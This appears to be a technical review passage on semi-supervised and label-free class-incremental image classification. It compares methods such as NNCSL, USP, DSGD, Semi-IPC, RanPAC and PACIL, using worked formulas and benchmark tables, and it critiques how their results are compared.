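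A hard label assigns an image to a single class, so a wrong one gives the true class a probability of zero. In *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that self-training often reinforces this mistake. They instead use soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. Their method starts with CLIP's predictions, which need only the class names, then corrects their biased class proportions and refines each prediction using a model of how the image features cluster.

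### Pseudo-labels from the nearest labelled images

Kang and colleagues' method, NNCSL, takes soft pseudo-labels from the labelled images in the batch. It adapts PAWS, a semi-supervised method that Mahmoud Assran and colleagues published in 2021. Each unlabelled image appears in two augmented views. Let $h$ be the projector's output for one view, $h_1, \dots, h_K$ the outputs for the labelled images, and $y_k$ a vector with a 1 for the class of labelled image $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The pseudo-label is

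$$\hat v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(\cos(h, h_k)/\epsilon)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(h, h_i)/\epsilon)}\; y_k$$

This is the weighted vote of a kNN probe, with every labelled image in the batch voting and the total scaled to 1. The other view's vote $v$ uses the same calculation with a higher temperature $\tau$. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_c \hat v_c \log v_c$.

Suppose the unlabelled image shows a cow and the batch has two labelled cows and two labelled horses. The table uses $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.1$.

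| Labelled image | Similarity to view 1 | Share of vote ($\epsilon$) | Similarity to view 2 | Share of vote ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow 1 | 0.8 | 0.865 | 0.6 | 0.237 |
| Cow 2 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| Horse 1 | 0.7 | 0.117 | 0.7 | 0.644 |
| Horse 2 | 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.4 | 0.032 |

View 1 gives a pseudo-label of 0.867 for cow and 0.133 for horse. The vote for view 2 is 0.324 for cow and 0.676 for horse, so the loss is about 1.03. If view 2 had given 0.676 for cow, the loss would have been 0.49. Training therefore moves the features of view 2 towards the labelled cows and away from the horses. The loss uses the labelled images only as reference points and doesn't train the network to reproduce their labels. Kang and colleagues think this is why the method overfits less.

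Without a balancing term, the network could give every image the same pseudo-label. PAWS prevents this by maximising the entropy of the average pseudo-label in the batch, which is highest when all classes appear equally often. This makes sense if the unlabelled images cover all the classes equally.

A replay buffer breaks the assumption that the unlabelled images are spread evenly over the labelled classes. If stored cats and dogs are added to the labelled cows and horses, the vote covers four classes, but the unlabelled images show only cows and horses. Correct pseudo-labels average (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69. Reaching the maximum of 1.39 requires labelling half the cows and horses as cats or dogs. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the entropy is highest when 90% of the probability goes to classes that aren't among the unlabelled images. When ImageNet-100 was split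 into twenty tasks, PAWS collapsed completely.

NNCSL removes old classes from the vote, so the pseudo-labels and the balancing term cover only the current task. A linear head makes the predictions at test time. It is trained with cross-entropy on labelled images from both old and new classes, so it learns to distinguish among all of them. Its loss has a weight of 0.005, because larger weights make the model overfit the labelled images again. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 1 gave 99.9% accuracy on the current task's labelled images and 77.1% on validation images, while 0.005 gave 97.9% and 78.9%.

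**Nearest-neighbour distillation.** The filter leaves the projector with no training signal from old classes, so NNCSL adds a second vote for each unlabelled image, using only stored images of old classes. It computes this vote with both the current network and the frozen copy, and trains the current vote to match the frozen one. If the frozen network's vote for a cow photograph is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, the current network is trained to give the same vote. Global distillation also trains the current network to match the frozen one, as with the fox photograph, but it uses the old head instead of stored images.

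The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, as each part is added in turn. The CIFAR runs used labels for 0.8% of the images (40 per class on CIFAR-10 and four per class on CIFAR-100) and a buffer of 500. The ImageNet-100 runs used 13 labels per class, twenty tasks and a buffer of 5,120.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 51.8 | 16.1 | collapsed |
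| With linear head | 53.0 | 17.2 | collapsed |
| With linear head and filter | 63.8 | 23.4 | 27.1 |
| With head, filter and distillation (NNCSL) | 73.2 | 26.8 | 29.3 |

The filter gives the largest gain on both CIFAR datasets and prevents the collapse on ImageNet-100. The head adds only about a point, though Kang and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

### Reserved positions and two kinds of pseudo-label

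USP, a 2025 method by Duan and colleagues, adds three losses to a FixMatch learner, all computed on a linear projection of the features.

**Reserved positions.** Before training starts, USP fixes one vector for each of the $K$ classes in the whole sequence, including classes that have yet to arrive. The vectors have the evenly spread arrangement that neural collapse produces, in which any two of 100 classes are 90.6° apart. For an image with features $f$ and label $y$, the loss is

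$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_y, f)/0.1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(e_i, f)/0.1)}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of class $i$. Unlabelled images take part if their pseudo-label passes the 0.95 threshold. The sum includes the vectors of future classes, so the loss keeps current features away from positions that later classes will need.

As with the task regions in *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting*, the learner must know the size of the sequence in advance, and the positions do not reflect similarities between classes.

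USP gives every unlabelled image a pseudo-label, whereas FixMatch leaves out those the classification head predicts with low confidence. USP keeps the head's label when its confidence is at least 0.95 and otherwise assigns the class whose labelled images have the most similar mean feature vector. If the head gives a cow photograph 0.55 for cow and 0.40 for horse, FixMatch skips it, but USP compares its features with the mean features for cow and horse. On five-task CIFAR-10 with 30 labels per class, leaving out the low-confidence images lowered USP's accuracy after the last task from 73.65% to 61.01%.

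Duan and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-100 with 20 labels per class. The combined rule was about as accurate as the head alone in the first task, and its advantage grew over later tasks. They attribute this to the stability of class means, which depend only on the features, while the head keeps growing and changing. The growing advantage could also arise because the class-mean rule, as they define it for training, chooses only among the current task's classes. By the tenth task it has ten classes to choose from, compared with a hundred for the head, so its accuracy relative to the head would improve even if class means were no more stable.

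Swapping the two rules, so that class means label the confident images and the head labels the rest, did worse than using either rule for all the images. USP also uses the original combination at test time, with the head classifying confident images and class means computed from the buffer classifying the rest. This did slightly better than using class means alone.

USP distils through class means. For each unlabelled image, it computes the similarities to the class means with both the current features and the frozen network's features, and trains the current similarities to match the frozen ones. As the formulas are written, the means are those of the current task's classes, so the loss limits how far the encoder can move on new images but, unlike NNCSL's second vote, doesn't tie those images to old classes. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, USP reached 38.25% accuracy after the last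 task with this loss, against 37.97% with ordinary distillation of the class scores and 33.56% with direct feature matching. Distilling through class means thus adds little over ordinary distillation, and of USP's three components the pseudo-labels matter most.

### Task membership, generated images and neighbourhoods

Boschini and colleagues' method, CCIC, uses a fact that the learner knows about every unlabelled image. Tasks have no classes in common, so a photograph from the current task can't show any class from an earlier one. For an unlabelled image $x$ and a stored image $x'$ from an earlier task, with network outputs $o(x)$ and $o(x')$, CCIC adds the loss

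$$\max\big(\alpha - \lVert o(x) - o(x') \rVert^2,\; 0\big)$$

which pushes the outputs apart until their squared distance reaches the margin $\alpha$. It also averages the predictions over three augmented copies of each unlabelled image, sharpens the result into a soft label, and trains on blends of images. At test time, a kNN classifier fitted to the buffer replaces the head.

CCIC does well when labels are plentiful but falls behind NNCSL when they are scarce. On CIFAR-10 with 1,250 labels per class and a buffer of 5,120, CCIC scored 84.7% in Kang and colleagues' tests and NNCSL scored 81.0%, or 84.5% when they gave its head more weight. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, CCIC scored 12.0% and NNCSL 27.5%. Kang and colleagues suspect that pushing whole tasks apart gathers unrelated classes together in feature space.

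ORDisCo trains a classifier together with a generative adversarial network that learns to produce images of a given class, and it replays generated images in later tasks. On five-task CIFAR-10 with 150 labels per class, ORDisCo scored 65.9%, while NNCSL scored 76.7% with a buffer of labelled images.

The generator takes up about as much memory as 5,000 images. When Kang and colleagues let NNCSL use that much memory to store real unlabelled images, its accuracy rose to 82.1%. But the supplement to *ORDisCo* reports that storing even 10,000 unlabelled images brought no further improvement for its own learner. Storing unlabelled images evidently helps only if the training method can learn from them.

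Fan and colleagues' sub-graph distillation, DSGD, tries to preserve relations between images because these depend less on the old network's class predictions. It treats the stored images as points in a network and imagines a walker who moves from one image to another with a probability that grows with their similarity. If $P$ is the matrix of these probabilities and $e_s$ marks the starting image $s$, the link from $s$ to image $x$ is

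$$\pi(s, x) = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[P^t e_s\big]_x$$

The loss is the squared difference between the old and new networks' links, summed over all starting images. Walks of several steps capture indirect relations. If the walker moves from A to B with probability 0.6 and from B to C with probability 0.5, the route through B links A to C with a strength of 0.3, even if A and C do not look much alike. On CIFAR-100 with 20 labels per class, lengthening the walk from one step to six raised average accuracy from 47.34% to 50.98%.

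DSGD still uses the old network's labels to some extent. For stored unlabelled images, it blends the old and current networks' predictions. If the $T$ in its formula is the number of the current task, the old network gets 88% of the weight in the second task and over 99% in the tenth. In the ablation, the baseline had an average accuracy of 45.75%. Adding the old network's pseudo-labels raised it to 47.67%, adding the walks alone raised it to 48.44%, and adding both raised it to 52.80%. The old network's labels therefore helped here, although they did harm in the earlier diagnostic tests.

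### Comparing the methods

The next table gives last accuracy (%) on ten-task CIFAR-100. Fan and colleagues and Duan and colleagues each built on two base methods, *iCaRL* and a method called DER. This DER freezes its encoder after every task and adds a new one, so a ten-task run ends with ten encoders. It is unrelated to the replay method DER in earlier sections, so it appears in the table as the growing network.

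| Method | Buffer | 20 labels per class | 25 | 80 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *iCaRL*, labels only | 2,000 | 13.92 | 15.29 | 19.10 | 30.73 |
| *iCaRL* with FixMatch | 2,000 | 23.40 | 31.25 | 32.21 | 41.38 |
| *iCaRL* with DSGD | 2,000 | 35.47 | 35.95 | 37.81 | 43.14 |
| *iCaRL* with USP | 5,120 | 41.30 | 38.25 | 44.20 | 43.80 |
| Growing network, labels only | 2,000 | 23.53 | 26.53 | 41.55 | 48.86 |
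| Growing network with FixMatch | 2,000 | 40.86 | 44.47 | 50.25 | 53.57 |
| Growing network with DSGD | 2,000 | 44.63 | 46.68 | 55.40 | 58.50 |
| Growing network with USP | 5,120 | 45.22 | 47.44 | 60.45 | 63.08 |
| NNCSL | 5,120 | 43.53 | 46.00 | 55.35 | 56.40 |
| Joint training | all | 42.27 | 49.97 | 58.11 | 64.08 |

With 20 labels per class, last accuracy is 13.9% for *iCaRL* trained on the labelled images alone, 43.5% for NNCSL and 45.2% for USP, so the unlabelled images help a great deal. For the growing network, though, FixMatch alone accounts for 17 of the 22 points between the labels-only run and USP.

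The smaller differences are less reliable. *iCaRL* with USP scored 3 points lower with 25 labels per class than with 20, which suggests that differences of that size can arise by chance. USP's lead over NNCSL with 20 labels is smaller, at 1.7 points. The DSGD rows come from Fan and colleagues' runs, whose buffer held 500 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled images, while USP's had room for 5,120. NNCSL also used a ResNet-18, a much larger network than the single ResNet-32 in *iCaRL*.

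On five-task CIFAR-10, DSGD has higher last accuracy than USP in three of four comparisons, despite its smaller buffer. USP has higher average accuracy in all four.

| Base method and labels per class | DSGD average | USP average | DSGD last | USP last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *iCaRL*, 30 | 77.33 | 79.66 | 76.41 | 70.43 |
| *iCaRL*, 150 | 84.14 | 84.78 | 79.69 | 78.21 |
| Growing network, 30 | 75.04 | 81.43 | 72.59 | 73.65 |
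| Growing network, 150 | 83.08 | 84.43 | 79.39 | 77.74 |

### A buffer larger than the labelled set

With 20 labels per class, only 2,000 of CIFAR-100's training images are labelled. The buffer in the NNCSL and USP runs holds 5,120 images, and both papers describe it as a store for labelled images. If so, neither method ever discards a labelled image, and by the tenth task only the unlabelled images from the first nine tasks are no longer available.

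Kang and colleagues' results for NNCSL show how much this matters. The table gives final accuracy (%) on ten-task CIFAR-100.

| Labels per class | Labelled images in all | Buffer of 500 | Buffer of 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 31.4 | 46.0 |
| 125 | 12,500 | 35.3 | 56.4 |

With four labels per class, both buffers hold the whole labelled set, and the larger one does not improve accuracy. With 25, only the larger buffer holds them all, and accuracy with it is almost 15 points higher. The 46.0% accuracy therefore comes from a learner that has lost no labels, as does NNCSL's 43.5% with 20 labels per class. Neither score is much evidence of how well the method would resist forgetting if old labelled images were no longer available. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels per class, NNCSL needed few stored images, reaching 69.2% with 50 and 73.2% with 500, but it fell to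 19.7% with none.

The contents of USP's buffer are less certain. Duan and colleagues varied its size on CIFAR-10 with 30 labels per class, or 300 labelled images in total. Last accuracy was 61.75% with 500 places and 70.43% with 5,120. Since 500 places already hold every labelled image, the extra 8.7 points must come from something else. The larger buffer may also have held unlabelled images, as Fan and colleagues' buffer does, or results may vary a lot between runs.

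Joint training is a poor upper reference here too. With 20 labels per class it scored 42.27%, lower than NNCSL and the growing network with either DSGD or USP. All else being equal, sequential training can't beat training on all the data at once, so the difference must come from the training recipe and network size. A small gap to this joint score therefore doesn't mean that a method forgets little.

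With 125 labels per class, a buffer of 20,000 images can hold all 12,500 labelled images, but USP still helps. It raised *iCaRL* with FixMatch from 46.56% to 55.17%, and the growing network from 54.83% to 61.33%. The 17.5-point gap between *iCaRL* with FixMatch and joint training (64.08%) fits Fan and colleagues' view that networks forget the unlabelled images, though training on the classes in separate tasks could also cause part of it.

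### Better learning or better retention

A method can end with higher accuracy because it learned each task better or because it forgot less. There is nothing to forget in the first task, so any lead there comes from learning. Duan and colleagues report accuracy after every task on twenty-task ImageNet-100, where they ran NNCSL themselves. The table's USP scores are for the growing network, and the last column gives the final accuracy that Kang and colleagues published for NNCSL. All numbers are percentages.

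| Labels per class | NNCSL, task 1 | USP, task 1 | NNCSL, task 20 | USP, task 20 | NNCSL, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 59.50 | 64.40 | 28.98 | 32.78 | 29.70 |
| 65 | 58.00 | 76.00 | 43.26 | 53.62 | 51.30 |
| 325 | 60.00 | 80.40 | 44.12 | 55.54 | 65.60 |

USP leads by up to 20 points after the first task, and its lead is smaller at the end for every number of labels. Its advantage in these runs therefore comes from learning the classes better in the first place. The ranking is also in doubt, because with 325 labels per class the published score for NNCSL is 10 points above USP's, while Duan and colleagues' run of NNCSL ended 21 points below that published score (last column).

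Duan and colleagues tested USP on photographs of birds by adding it to UaD-CIE, an earlier method for this setting. The network first learned 100 species with all labels, then ten more species per task with five labels each. Adding USP raised final accuracy on the later species from 42.49% to 54.57%, and final overall accuracy by about 5 points. However, the network forgot more of the first 100 species. Accuracy on them fell over the sequence from 78.21% to 66.66% with USP, and from 75.87% to 69.13% without it.

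The evidence for NNCSL's distillation loss is mixed. Kang and colleagues compared several losses on five-task CIFAR-100, measuring percentage accuracy on each task after training on all five.

| Distillation | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| Class scores | 27.8 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 35.4 | 31.7 |
| Features | 26.5 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 43.9 | 37.1 |
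| Nearest-neighbour | 32.2 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 46.8 | 38.5 |

Distilling the class scores raised accuracy slightly on the first two tasks but lowered it by 5 points on the newest, so it protected old classes but impaired the learning of new ones. Nearest-neighbour distillation raised accuracy on every task. Its 1.5-point gain on the fifth task must come from better learning, because no later task followed to cause forgetting. The larger gains on earlier tasks could come from better learning or less forgetting.

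On twenty-task ImageNet-100, Kang and colleagues also reported that a task's accuracy fell between when the network learned it and the end of training by an average of 18.25 points without distillation and 17.15 with it. If these figures belong to the runs with 13 labels per class, accuracy just after learning a task averaged about 44.4% without distillation and 45.6% with it. Better learning and better retention would then each account for about half of the 2.2-point gain in final accuracy.

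Kang and colleagues suggest that most of the forgetting occurs on the first task. They report averages of −9.23 and −11.3 when that task is excluded, with the network that uses distillation forgetting more. These figures are inconsistent with the full averages, because the first task would have had to lose more than 100 points.

### Freezing a pre-trained encoder

Semi-IPC, the method in *Towards Non-Exemplar Semi-Supervised Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Liu, 2024), avoids feature forgetting by keeping its encoder frozen. The encoder is a ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels, using BYOL, on ImageNet with the test classes removed. Semi-IPC stores no images and uses five labels per class.

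Semi-IPC learns one vector, called a prototype, for each class. Its classifier gives class $i$ a probability proportional to $\exp(-\gamma \lVert f(x) - \varphi_i \rVert^2)$, where $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $\varphi_i$ is the prototype and $\gamma$ is a temperature. When new classes arrive, the old prototypes stay fixed. Semi-IPC adds random noise to them to simulate features of the old classes, so that training can still compare old classes with new ones. It also trains on the current task's unlabelled images using confident pseudo-labels, as in FixMatch, but takes each label from the nearest prototype.

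The table shows what each part contributes to last accuracy (%) on ten-task CIFAR-100.

| Classifier on the frozen features | Last accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class means of the labelled images | 52.56 |
| Learned prototypes | 54.88 |
| With pseudo-labelled images | 60.05 |
| With old prototypes fixed | 62.02 |
| With a penalty for moving away from the class's images | 64.22 |
| With generated old features (Semi-IPC) | 65.29 |

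With an encoder that never trained on CIFAR-100, simple class means from five labelled images per class score higher than NNCSL, which reaches 46.0% with 25 labels per class and every label stored. The pre-trained encoder therefore accounts for most of Semi-IPC's lead over methods that start from random weights. The unlabelled images raise the accuracy of the learned prototypes by about 5 points.

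Liu and colleagues also tested FixMatch and other standard semi-supervised methods with the same pre-trained encoder on five CIFAR-100 tasks. FixMatch was more accurate than Semi-IPC at first but fell behind as the tasks went on. Irrelevant images had little effect on Semi-IPC. In a CIFAR-100 sequence that began with 60 fully labelled classes, its average accuracy fell from 76.80% to 76.61% with an extra 20% of unlabelled images from unknown classes. The accuracy of UaD-CE, an earlier method with a buffer of 2,000, fell from 63.93% to 60.30%.

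### Newer methods

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) address the forgetting of unlabelled images in *Memory replay with unlabeled data for semi-supervised class-incremental learning via temporal consistency*. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Smart Memory Replay*, their method builds on FixMatch, replays unlabelled images from earlier tasks, and uses a measure of temporal consistency to regularise training.

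*Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) uses no labels for new classes. It trains existing class-incremental methods on pseudo-labels selected by confidence. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, its results were competitive with those of supervised methods, and its final accuracy was more than 5% higher than that of methods designed to discover new classes without labels.

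*SPRINT* (2026) applies the few-label setting to tabular data rather than images. It computes each new class's prototype from the few labelled rows and from pseudo-labelled rows, and rehearses the original classes in the same training step. Like the large image buffers, this rehearsal avoids one cause of forgetting by relying on stored labelled data from the original classes.

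## Class-incremental learning on frozen contrastive encoders

With a frozen pre-trained encoder and five labels per class, Semi-IPC was more accurate than networks trained from random weights with 25 labels per class. Many recent methods also freeze the encoder and learn only a classifier, but they use encoders pre-trained on far larger datasets. Because the encoder doesn't change, a cat photograph has the same features after the last task as after the first, so there is no feature forgetting.

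Freezing may be stricter than necessary, since Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no feature forgetting in pre-trained networks that continued training. But fixed features also let us compute the best linear classifier with an exact formula that doesn't require old images.

CLIP and DINO are widely used encoders. CLIP's training loss resembles SimCLR's, with a caption in place of the second view. It trains the model to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and each caption to its own image. DINO uses only images, and is trained to match the output of a slowly moving average of itself on different crops of the same image. It uses no negatives, so it is contrastive only in a loose sense.

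CLIP classifies images by class name, so it needs no training on new classes. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) ran an unchanged CLIP through class-incremental benchmarks and found that it beat the specialised methods of the time. Tang and colleagues tested an unchanged CLIP on ten-task CIFAR-100 and reported an average accuracy of 81.81% and a last accuracy of 71.38%. The 10-point difference comes from the growing list of classes rather than forgetting, because no weights changed between tasks.

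### A classifier built from two running sums

Let $X$ hold the frozen features of all the training images, one row per image, and let $Y$ hold their labels, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert XW - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives $X^\top X W + \lambda W = X^\top Y$, and therefore

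$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C, \qquad G = X^\top X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad C = X^\top Y$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, and column $k$ of $C$ is the sum of the feature vectors of class $k$. Both matrices are sums over images, so when a task arrives, the learner adds its images' contributions to $G$, adds a column to $C$ for each new class, recomputes $W$ and discards the images. For a given $\lambda$, this gives the same classifier as ridge regression on all the images at once, regardless of task order.

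Suppose the features have two dimensions and $\lambda$ is 1. The first task brings one cat at (1, 0) and one dog at (0, 1), so $G$ is the identity matrix and $(G + I)^{-1}$ halves every vector. The second task brings a cow at (−1, −1), which adds 1 to every entry of $G$. The inverse becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

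| Class | Column of $C$ | Weights after task 1 | Weights after task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.375, −0.125) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (−0.125, 0.375) |
| Cow | (−1, −1) | – | (−0.25, −0.25) |

The classifier gets all three images right. The cow image, for example, scores 0.5 for cow and −0.25 for each of the other classes. The cat weights changed even though the update used no cat images, because all the classes share one inverse matrix. *SPARCL* (2026) highlights this coupling. In this example, the updated weights are exactly those that fitting all three images together would give, so the classifier learns to separate cats from cows without ever having images of both at once.

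This is a linear probe, fitted with a squared-error loss, that a learner can update using $G$ and $C$ instead of labelled images of the old classes. A probe fitted with cross-entropy can't be updated this way, because no fixed set of sums determines its solution. The match with joint training holds only for a linear classifier on frozen features, and a network whose encoder was trained on all the data could still do much better.

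### Random features in RanPAC

A nearest class mean classifier uses the columns of $C$, divided by the number of images in each class, and ignores $G$. Class means from a pre-trained encoder are often similar because all the classes share some large features. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives these shared features less weight. In *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) found that this raised training accuracy from 64% to 75% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

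Before computing the sums, RanPAC also expands the features from 768 to 10,000 dimensions by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix, then applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$. This can help in the earlier example of dogs at −1 and +1 and cats at 0, where a linear probe fails. The two outputs $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$ add up to 1 for both kinds of dog and 0 for the cats, so a linear classifier can separate them. Without the nonlinear function, the extra dimensions brought no gain on ImageNet-R.

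Before these steps, RanPAC can adapt the encoder by training a small added module on the first task and then freezing it. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The first four rows report class-incremental learning with ten tasks, full labels, no stored images and no task identity at test time. The Cars dataset contains photographs of car models.

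| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 83.4 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| Ridge | 87.0 | 67.6 | 62.2 |
| Ridge on random features | 89.0 | 71.8 | 66.0 |
| The same, after adapting on task 1 | 92.2 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| Linear probe, all data at once | 87.9 | 72.0 | 51.7 |
| Whole network, all data at once | 93.8 | 86.6 | 86.9 |

On Cars, plain ridge regression beats the jointly trained linear probe by more than 10 points, although both are linear classifiers on the same features. The probe was evidently far from the best linear classifier for those features, so beating it means less than it seems to. Training the whole network on all the data is a harder baseline to match. RanPAC comes within 2 points of it on CIFAR-100 but stays about 9 points short on the other two datasets, whose images look less like ordinary ImageNet photographs. Adapting on the first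 task also helps most on those two datasets, but it makes the result depend on which classes come first.

The sums can take more memory than the images they replace. With 10,000 random features, $G$ has 100 million entries, which take 400 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each, while the whole CIFAR-100 training set takes about 154 megabytes. But $G$ stays the same size however many images arrive, and it replaces photographs that a learner may not be allowed to keep.

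*AnaCP* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2025) uses the same algebra to adjust the features themselves. It gives each class a target position instead of a column of ones and zeros, and fits a layer that maps the class's images there. The targets start at the class means and then move apart, which imitates the pull and push of a contrastive loss without gradient training. Because the method stores each class's feature mean, it can revise the targets and recompute the layer when new classes arrive, without using old images. Momeni and colleagues report accuracy comparable to joint training when the encoder is strong.

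### Choosing an encoder, and whether to keep training it

Task order does not reduce the accuracy of a closed-form classifier, so linear-probe comparisons of frozen encoders are a reasonable guide to how they would perform on tasks learned in sequence. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same images for 20 epochs, so that only the supervision differed. The two had similar probe accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CLIP gave more similar features to images that shared an object category or contained similar text.

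At full scale, labels no longer give a clear advantage. *DINOv3* (2025), which learns from images alone, reports linear probes on ImageNet comparable to those of encoders trained with labels or captions. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds, it beat its predecessor DINOv2 by 13 points and came close to the best caption-trained model. A learner with labels can therefore use either kind of encoder, but one that has only class names needs a model like CLIP, because DINO has no text encoder to turn a name into a classifier.

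The evidence on whether to keep training the encoder is mixed. *CIFNet* (2025) compared frozen encoders and closed-form classifiers with methods that continue training the encoder. On CIFAR-100, TagFex, which keeps adapting a pre-trained network, had the best average and last accuracy. On ImageNet-100 and CORe50, a set of 50 household objects, frozen encoders had the best average accuracy. *TAP* (2026) likewise found frozen CLIP competitive when it combined image statistics for each class with features of the class descriptions.

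Training the encoder further makes the stored sums outdated, because they describe features from the old encoder. Rao, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, correct the stored statistics with a fixed set of unlabelled images. They run these images through the encoder before and after each update, measure how far each image's features move, and shift every old class by the movement of the images most like it. This works to the extent that old classes move with the images that resemble them, a condition that Learning without Forgetting also relies on.

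### Labels from class names alone

*Naming to Learn* (Li, Yang and Zhou, 2026) uses no labelled images. Each task provides the names of its new classes and a set of unlabelled images that show only those classes. The paper's method, N2L, labels each image with the name CLIP finds most probable. It then refines the labels over three rounds, each time fitting a ridge classifier to a compressed version of the features and relabelling the images. Images with uncertain labels get less weight, as do images of classes that received too many labels. The final ridge classifier is the same as one fitted to all the pseudo-labelled images together, so the method forgets nothing, but it also learns the errors in the pseudo-labels.

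*Annotation-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) works in a similar setting but tunes parts of CLIP on confident pseudo-labels and replays retrieved ImageNet pictures.

Tang and colleagues replace such hard labels with soft ones. On the first 50 classes of a dataset of aircraft variants, CLIP's top name was wrong for most images. Their method, PACIL, keeps a probability for every class in the task. The argument for this rests on the formula for $W$, which is linear in the labels. Leaving out the weights that balance the classes, and writing $y_i$ for the unknown true label of image $i$ as a vector of ones and zeros, the average classifier over all the possible labellings is

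$$\mathbb{E}[W_{\text{true}}] = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \sum_i x_i\, \mathbb{E}[y_i]^\top$$

and $\mathbb{E}[y_i]$ is just the list of class probabilities for image $i$. Training on the probabilities therefore gives, in expectation, the classifier that the true labels would give.

Suppose the label of the earlier cow example at (−1, −1) is unknown, with a probability of 0.6 for cow and 0.4 for horse. Training on the label "cow" gives cow weights of (−0.25, −0.25) and horse weights of zero, and training on "horse" gives the reverse. Training on the probabilities gives the 60–40 average of these two outcomes, (−0.15, −0.15) for cow and (−0.10, −0.10) for horse, whereas a hard label gives all the weight to cow.

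The argument requires correct probabilities, and CLIP's are wrong partly because of the class names. CLIP gives too little probability to some names, such as an aircraft variant named without its manufacturer. PACIL can correct this by adding a separate constant to each class's score, chosen so that every class receives the same total probability over the task's images. This correction does harm if one class has more images than the others.

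PACIL chooses between raw and balanced predictions based on how the image features cluster. Suppose CLIP's raw predictions put 80% of a two-class task in class A. PACIL starts from the balanced predictions, 50% each, and revises them using the clusters. If class A rises to 70%, more than halfway back to 80%, PACIL treats the imbalance as real and uses the raw predictions. If it rises only to 55%, PACIL keeps the balanced ones. Always using raw predictions lowered average accuracy by 5.26 points on the aircraft images, and always balancing lowered it by 4.07 points on SUN, a set of scenes with unequal classes. The rule matched the better choice on both but rarely beat it, so its main benefit is avoiding the worse choice.

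A second clustering pass then produces the final labels. It multiplies each image's probability for each class by a factor that is larger the closer the image is to that class's centre, recomputes the centres, and repeats. At test time, PACIL adds the classifier's scores to CLIP's predictions. It sets their relative weights after each task, scoring each image with a classifier that leaves that image out. Ridge regression has a formula for these scores. On average, the ridge classifier got 90% of the weight, compared with a fixed 80% in N2L.

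The table shows last accuracy (%) after ten equal tasks, using a frozen CLIP vision transformer with no stored images and no task identity at test time. CUB has 200 classes of birds, ObjectNet has 200 classes here, and the other two datasets have 100 each.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ObjectNet | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training | 71.38 | 63.72 | 26.43 | 17.16 |
| N2L | 81.13 | 76.48 | 41.59 | 40.21 |
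| PACIL | 82.71 | 80.38 | 41.62 | 49.70 |
| PACIL with true labels | 83.55 | 81.23 | 46.19 | 61.78 |

On CIFAR-100 and CUB, the missing labels reduce accuracy by less than a point. Some of the gain over CLIP without further training comes from the set-up, because the label for a training image is chosen from only the ten or twenty classes in its task, while a test image could belong to any class. Across nine datasets and six versions of CLIP, PACIL had higher average accuracy than N2L in 105 of 108 comparisons, typically by about 2 points. Its lead is largest on the aircraft dataset, where CLIP is weakest, and disappears on ObjectNet, where CLIP is also weak but images of the same class don't cluster well.

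The soft labels' contribution to this is less clear. Replacing them with hard labels lowered average accuracy in all eight settings tested, by at most 1.99 points, while skipping the clustering lowered accuracy by up to 4.18 points. On CUB, hard labels gave slightly better last accuracy than soft labels without clustering. The theory also concerns squared error and doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

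### Errors that later tasks cannot correct

Once a task ends, its images are no longer available and their labels are part of $C$, so a closed-form classifier preserves wrong labels as exactly as correct ones. Accordingly, Tang and colleagues' error bound sums the label errors of every image seen so far.

Dividing the same 100 aircraft classes differently, with 50 in the first task and ten in each of the next five, shows the effect. With true labels, last accuracy is 61.78% under both divisions, as expected for a method that ignores order. Without labels, it falls from 49.70% to 39.80%. The encoder and images are the same, so the drop of about 10 points comes from the labels the method assigns. It now has to choose among 50 names at once in the first task, and it doesn't revisit those choices in later tasks.

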